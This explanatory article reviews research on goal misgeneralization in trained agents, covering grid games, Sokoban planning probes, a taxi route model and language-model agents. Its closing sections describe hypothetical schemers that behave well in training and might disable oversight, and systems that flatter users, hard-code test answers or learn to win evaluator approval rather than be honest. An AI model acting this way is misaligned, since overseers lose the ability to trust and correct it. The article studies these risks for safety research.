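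Unlike most agents, this one received its past rewards as an input, so it had information that following the bot reduced its reward. Like most of Hershberger's chicks, it kept doing what had worked in its home environment while the results got worse. Its failure is better evidence that it lacked the intended goal than the coin agent's failure is, because the coin agent received no sign that anything had gone wrong.

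Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to bring about an outcome. They don't claim to have found such a search.

The researchers tested their definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths went efficiently to the goal, and others went just as efficiently to where the goal used to be. For both kinds, the formula gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent had produced the path. Other paths wandered at random unless they met a memorized route, and for these the probability was about 0.07.

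The formula therefore distinguishes heading for the wrong place from wandering, but the test was easy because, as in Orseau and colleagues' own experiments, no device on the list could steer toward a distant place. Any efficient trip was bound to look like pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate these probabilities for their trained agents, and they note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex games.

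### A wrong goal, or a heuristic with wide reach?

The coin agent could have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. The wall was therefore not the outcome it was pursuing. The remaining description, "move right," gives a direction rather than an outcome, and it predicts the agent's behavior much as "moves downhill from wherever it is" predicts a ball's. It also fits the agent's endless jumping against a solid wall. The agent's jumps over obstacles are weak evidence of a goal, because training had included many arrangements of the same obstacles.

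The critic's value estimates give another reason to doubt that the coin agent had the goal of reaching the end. They were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. If the agent had been choosing moves to reach the situations with the highest estimates, it should have stopped there or turned back.

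The actor and the critic share most of their network, but the actor had come to depend on direction and the critic on the wall. In the training levels, moving right always led to the wall, so the mismatch did not hurt performance. During play, the actor alone determines the moves. No single outcome accounts for both outputs, so "the agent wants to reach the end" describes the whole system poorly, even though it predicts many of its runs.

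The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal. The route to the top right corner of a maze often leads left or down first, so an agent that moved up or right whenever possible would get stuck in dead ends. This agent reached the corner in mazes it had not seen before, just as a robot with the goal of being under a lamp would go around a barrier. But it had trained on many mazes, so ordinary walls were part of its home environment. An experimenter could learn more by adding an obstacle that never appeared in training, such as a one-way door, and letting the agent observe how the obstacle works.

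The agent with too many keys is harder to classify. It went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need, which fits the goal of having as many keys as possible. But the game also displayed the agent's keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures, which would not have gained it any keys, while chests stayed closed. The rule "approach anything that looks like a key" explains both behaviors. But, as with the frog and the pellet, the agent could also have been pursuing keys and mistaken the pictures for them.

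### Agents that break down

Many agents stop playing effectively when their game changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered old Atari games, mostly in ways meant to make them easier. If they had made the games harder, a failure could have meant either that an agent had learned the wrong cues or that it had reached its limits, as Simon's overloaded bridge does.

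In one of these games, Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so its height is a good guide to where the ball is. The researchers froze that paddle whenever the ball was traveling toward the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game did worse after this change. Earlier analyses of what on the screen influenced such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball.

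In another game, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. Across 15 games, with one altered version of each, people improved in 13. IMPALA, which coped best among the agents working directly from the screen, lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of the games.

Some agents first convert the screen into a list of objects and their positions. Color changes hardly affected them, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. Trouble recognizing objects therefore explains only part of the drop in performance.

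The comparison with people is indirect because they could keep learning during the test, while the agents' policies were fixed. The participants practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. People may have succeeded partly by relearning, which experimenters who use devaluation try to prevent. The results are good evidence that the agents depended on incidental features of their games, but weaker evidence about what people had learned before the change.

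A breakdown in performance also doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. The Pong agent may be trying to return the ball but misjudging where it is, or it may have learned only to line its paddle up with the other one. In either case, we would expect it to miss when the other paddle stops. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, either case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also achieving something else.

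### Which goal does training select?

The 2022 experiments showed that training can produce an unintended goal, or something that looks like one, but they gave only a rough idea of which one to expect. Langosco and colleagues suggested that networks would tend to learn whatever was easier to recognize or came up more often than the intended reward, such as keys, which come before chests. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from the same year, conjectured that agents adopt the simplest goal that works in training. It argued that "go to the end of the level" should fix fewer of the network's numbers than "pick up the coin and go to the end," so more networks would implement it. In a network with only three numbers, for example, fixing one would leave a plane of possibilities, while fixing two would leave only a line. The post reported no experiments, and a commenter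 suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

More recent work connects simplicity with the order of learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyze an idealized learner that, after *n* games, favors policies with a low value of

$$F = nG+\lambda\ln n.$$

*G* is the policy's *regret*, the average amount by which its reward falls short of the best possible. *λ* measures its complexity, roughly how precisely the network's numbers have to be set to produce it. Suppose a simple policy has more regret than a complex one by δ*G* and less complexity by δ*λ*. The learner switches to the complex policy when

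$$\frac{n}{\ln n}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

If δ*λ* is 30 and δ*G* is 0.01, the switch comes after about 31,000 games. If the games that reveal the simple policy's weakness are ten times rarer, so that δ*G* is 0.001, the switch comes after about 386,000.

The exact relation between this idealized process and real training is still unknown, but Elliott and colleagues observed similar stages in a small experiment. An agent had to reach cheese in an 11-by-11 grid without inner walls. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the games and in a random square in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next, it headed for the top left region by a route that passed through the cheese if possible. Later still, it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and measured complexity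 rose.

An experimenter who moved the cheese early in training would find the agent following a heuristic, but one who moved it later would find the agent tracking the cheese. Adams's rats changed in the opposite direction, since long training made their lever pressing less sensitive to the food's value.

An agent's earlier training can matter as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score *v* for each agent and assumed that

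$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

Some agents were trained in mazes with only one object, so training had not required consistent choices between objects. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object these agents chose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. But consistency alone doesn't establish a goal, because a rule of approaching whatever looks most like a cross would also produce consistent scores.

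Shape generally influenced these choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues' agent had chosen the yellow gem over the red line, so their result from one pair of objects was a poor guide to what networks generally do.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum approaches a target. In a simplified version, all features learn equally fast and the target is 1. An agent that trains on red crosses and then on red rings ends up with these values:

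| Feature | After red crosses | After red rings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5, shared between red and ring. Afterwards a red ring is worth 1 but a red cross is worth 1.25, so the agent should slightly prefer its old goal, even though its latest training rewarded only rings. If the second object had been a black ring, the value of "ring" would have reached 0.5.

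The trained agents showed both underlying effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that the two objects shared made the new feature harder to learn. The full model, which lets agents learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another, predicted the choices of twice-trained agents even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained once. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounted for little of the overall variation. All the agents used one type of network in one type of maze, and Brown and Young ran each training history only once.

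### Choosing levels that separate the goals

Training can remove an unintended goal if it includes situations where that goal and the intended one call for different actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but gave no reward. In 25-step training games, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When this agent played 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

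Sometimes an agent's own progress creates the new situation. Another of their agents earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While it was still unskilled, it had to get better at chopping either to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it was skilled, it cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees. In versions where a cleared forest never grew back, it could not recover.

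The coin agent improved with 2 percent random levels, but so few may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction *α* of the training levels separate the intended goal from the unintended one. A policy that pursues the unintended goal but acts perfectly in all the other levels has an average reward at most *α* below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within *ε* of the best, it can stop at this one whenever *α* ≤ *ε*. For example, this could happen if 1 percent of the levels separate the goals and *ε* is 0.02.

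An alternative, minimax regret, trains the agent on the levels where its current policy has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest below the best possible score. If the agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. When the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within *ε* of the minimax optimum therefore has an average regret of at most *ε* under any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture used in the test.

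In the experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels needed about 10 percent of them to separate the goals in a cheese-in-the-corner game and in a version of keys and chests. About 1 percent was enough in a game where the cheese normally lay on a dish. Programs that searched for high-regret levels usually needed fewer. The most capable program could also edit levels and was given the best possible score in each. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it had to estimate the best score from past games, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because agents rarely scored high by chance in levels with few chests, which made the regret estimates there unreliable.

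The guarantee covers only levels the designers can build, and it assumes that the reward in them is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, in general, training in environments that are ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. It applies the result to systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Such a system may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. A search for high-regret levels wouldn't help, because honest answers and answers the evaluator will approve earn the same reward until the evaluator makes a mistake, and then the approved answers earn more.

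## Language-model agents in altered tasks, and evidence from their internals

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word or symbol in a text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes and sends back the results. The agents that ran after coins and cheese had no input that specified what earned a reward. A language-model agent usually has written instructions that specify this, so an experimenter can change the goal by changing a sentence, just as someone can give the minimax player new rules.

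Rewriting a language-model agent's instructions makes it easier to tell whether the agent is pursuing an outcome or following a cue. If the instructions say to reach the square marked G, the experimenter can change them to say that K now marks the destination and G means nothing. An agent that pursues the stated outcome should immediately head for K, while one that is drawn to the letter G should keep heading for G.

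It is harder to know what the home environment of a language model contained, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and nobody can list every maze, puzzle and game in it. A maze that is new to the experimenter may have appeared in that text, and even a truly new maze can contain familiar objects. Keys, for example, appear in many games and stories in which picking one up is a good idea.

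### Finding the goal in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internals anyone can examine. They showed the agent a whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The agent chose one move at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each combination of size and density, they made ten random grids and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

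| Grids | Moves that lay on a shortest path |
|---|---|
| 7 by 7, all densities | 97.3% |
| 11 by 11, all densities | 84.1% |
| 15 by 15, all densities | 78.7% |
| Open floor, all sizes | 100% |
| Maze without loops, all sizes | 66.6% |

The perfect score on open floors is weak evidence of a goal-pursuing search, because the rule "reduce the distance to G" is enough to achieve it. In a maze, that rule often fails because the route first leads away from G. An agent that avoided walls but picked a direction along each corridor at random would be right about half the time, so 66.6 percent is only moderately better than random choice. A drop in accuracy on harder grids is also only weak evidence against the goal, since an agent with limited ability would show it whatever it was pursuing.

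The researchers also changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They rotated each one, reflected it, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected any of their measures. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to information relevant to the task and not to incidental features of particular grids.

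But this comparison could miss some incidental preferences. Suppose an agent tends to move right. Reflecting a grid hurts that agent if the goal was on the right and helps it if the goal was on the left. If goals were equally common on both sides, the average change would be close to zero, so the test would not detect the preference. The tested agent's high accuracy in small grids with goals in various places is better evidence against a preference for a fixed direction.

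In another version, the researchers hid each cell until the agent came near it. The agent then ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The researchers left this version out of their main study because they couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

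### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal. The agent can therefore pursue an intermediate outcome when the stated goal requires one.

Removing the door made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them. About 3 percent of its moves were suboptimal, and 75 percent of those were toward the key. That 75 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the agent's mistakes would have gone the same way in a grid without a key. The detours are more informative, because the agent was instructed to take the fewest possible steps.

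A third type of grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. This preference doesn't count against the agent having the stated goal, because a system that cared only about reaching the goal quickly could choose between equally short routes in any way. The agent succeeded in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent of runs in matching grids without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced it. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key present.

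These results fit an agent that pursues the goal in its instructions but is also drawn to a cue that usually goes along with progress. The keys-and-chests agent also collected useless keys, but nobody had told it what to achieve. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may have learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. The attraction to keys could also come from the prompt, which explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by describing a meaningless symbol the same way, or by leaving the key in the grid and removing its description.

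### Having an ability and using it

An agent may also fail because it doesn't use abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal. If *R* is the agent's result on a task, their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use of abilities}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

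A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did poorly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If an agent's abilities would let it average 17.5 centimeters but it averages only 17, it gains 2 of the 2.5 centimeters it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.8.

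The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8-centimeter block, that is 0.8 centimeters, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. The researchers tested the agent's height estimation separately, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated just as well while building. Other tasks also required the agent to plan, for example how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to carry out the plan despite distractions.

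All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both scored very high on planning and building, although neither did that task perfectly. GPT-4o built given arrangements almost flawlessly when that was its only task but did no better than the others in the larger task, so its score was lower.

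Encouragement in the prompt ("really go for it") improved results somewhat, and discouragement made them worse, but the encouraged model still did worse than its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The measure assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a subtask alone as it does on the same subtask within the full task. It also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing the stated goal but giving something else more weight. Even repeated measuring is ambiguous, because a model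 can repeat a command when it is stuck in a loop.

Ordinary tests of ability don't show what a system is pursuing either. In a test made up of games, each game defines success, so a score measures how well a system can reach that outcome, not what it would favor elsewhere. One system might try to complete each game as its designer intended, while another might try to make the game register a win by any means. They would get the same score until a programming error allowed a win without completing the game.

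A high score does make later failures more informative, because a lack of ability then becomes a less likely explanation for them.

### What an agent's mistakes look like from inside

When GPT-OSS-20B makes a wrong move, it may have the goal's position wrong, or it may not be heading for the goal. Researchers can't tell which from the move alone, but they can try to find out by examining the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They usually use a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as the goal's position, from the activations.

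Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what was in each cell of the grid. The best probe was right for about 70 percent of cells. It found the rough positions of the agent and the goal but often assigned the same label to several neighboring cells, and it was less accurate at identifying walls. Even in the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

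The researchers worked out which moves would have been best if these decoded maps were correct. On average, about 58 percent of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on open ground two of the four moves are often optimal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look reasonable. Overall, the true grid predicted about 87 percent of the agent's moves, and the decoded map predicted 82.5 percent. The researchers got a better match by considering up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each added position can make more moves count as optimal.

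They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the agent wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, since paths often continue in a straight line. Still, a larger decoder did no better overall, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze itself.

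A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Its results also can't show whether the network represents a destination or just the letter G, because that letter always marked the goal. To find out what information the agent uses, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

Arghal and colleagues did this by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They chose pairs of grids that required different moves. Copying the activations in any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 attempts, even though probes could read positions from those layers. Copying them in all layers at once did change the move. This shows that the method can work, but it gives little evidence about which representation matters, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid symbols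 is almost the same as showing the network the other grid. The researchers therefore leave open whether the maps and plans they decoded cause the agent's moves.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have stronger causal evidence for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that learned the game without a built-in model of how moves change the board. For each square, probes predicted which side the player would next enter it from and which direction the player would next push a box off it. These predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

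To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers made levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally took the short route. The researchers altered the activations to mark the short route as squares the player would never enter, and the start of the long route as the path to take.

| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random changes of similar size |
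|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random changes sometimes worked too, though results varied widely between attempts. Changes based on the decoded plan worked much more often, so the network acts on the plan as well as representing it.

The decoded plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. A good set of heuristics might explain the player's moves in an ordinary level, but it is harder to explain in that way a plan that forms, changes when a wall appears and controls the next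 moves.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan in the network that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead and affected what the network did. They also explained why the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Circling gives the network more time to compute, and training rewards this. An observer using Lee and McShea's persistence measure, which would score each step by whether it brought the player closer to a solution, might have counted the circles as aimless.

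Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They report that certain parts of the network's memory each stand for pushing boxes in one direction, and that the network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. This resembles the minimax player's search, although nobody programmed the network to do it. Okasha thought goals were most likely to be objective where a representation of the end state helps produce the behavior. This network comes close to meeting that description, because it builds routes backward from the target squares.

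### A taxi model that lost its place

Internal evidence has also changed how researchers interpret a well-known behavioral failure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always chose a legal next turn and often found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, the networks' route-finding broke down. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City."

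They had good reason not to rely on legal moves. They describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that names a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without keeping any record of the board. As a broader test, the follow-up *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposed retraining a network many times on small artificial datasets and checking whether it extrapolates from them in ways consistent with the structure of its original domain.

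Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi network trained on random walks through the city and found a much better map than its routes suggested. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they altered the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the network chose the turn that would have reached the destination from there. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. The map was less accurate for the streets between intersections. Given an intersection and a turn, the network responded most strongly to the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets.

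The network also contained what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a set of activations that represented the direction of the destination. When they set it to another direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. So the map alone doesn't explain which way the taxi went.

The researchers then repeated the detour test. At each step, the software had a 75 percent chance of forcing the least likely legal turn, and it stopped forcing turns once the taxi had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The network made an illegal move on 25.6 percent of these rides. The detours had left the taxi far from its destination after many moves, which almost never happened in training. In this situation, the network's signal for the taxi's current position became weak, and signals for other intersections could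 become stronger than it. The network then chose a turn that was legal at a different intersection.

In a related test with long rides but no forced detours, removing the interfering signals cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure. The same kinds of repair helped on rides with detours. The detour failures were therefore largely capability failures. The network had a map and a representation of its destination, but it no longer represented its current location correctly. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a map in terms of the routes a network produces, and the network still does not meet that definition. Their result does not show that the network lacks an internal map or that it has stopped heading for its destination.

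### Motives that fit the same training

For more capable systems, the practical worry is that several motives could produce the same good behavior throughout training. To predict which motives are likely to remain after training, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from December 2025, proposes that a pattern of thinking is more likely to influence the finished system if the actions it causes in training lead the training process to keep it.

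The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of system that training could produce. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants training to select it. A schemer wants something else in the long run and does well in training to gain influence later. A kludge has several narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. If only one way of behaving earns the most reward, the best version of each will behave that way during training.

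Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges would behave differently from one another once their developers put them to use. The post argues that a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training. A schemer might disable oversight or try to influence how developers train later systems. Catching a system cheating on a programming test therefore isn't enough to tell how dangerous it is.

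The argument concerns what could happen and doesn't show how common each motive is. Its author also says the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which might matter more than selection. Systems may also influence one another after training, as people do through culture.

An experimenter could distinguish a reward-seeker from a kludge by creating a new way to get reward that the kludge's habits would not lead it to. A schemer is harder to identify because it has a reason to behave well in any setting it takes for training or testing, so any test it recognizes is effectively part of its home environment.

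Internal evidence could help, since a schemer has to represent something about its situation that a kludge need not. But the Sokoban researchers knew that a plan in their game would be about the squares the player and the boxes would cross. It is much less clear what to look for in a language model that might have an unknown long-term aim. Even if researchers identified the aim correctly, the model's next action would also depend on its beliefs about the new setting, which its past behavior may not reveal.
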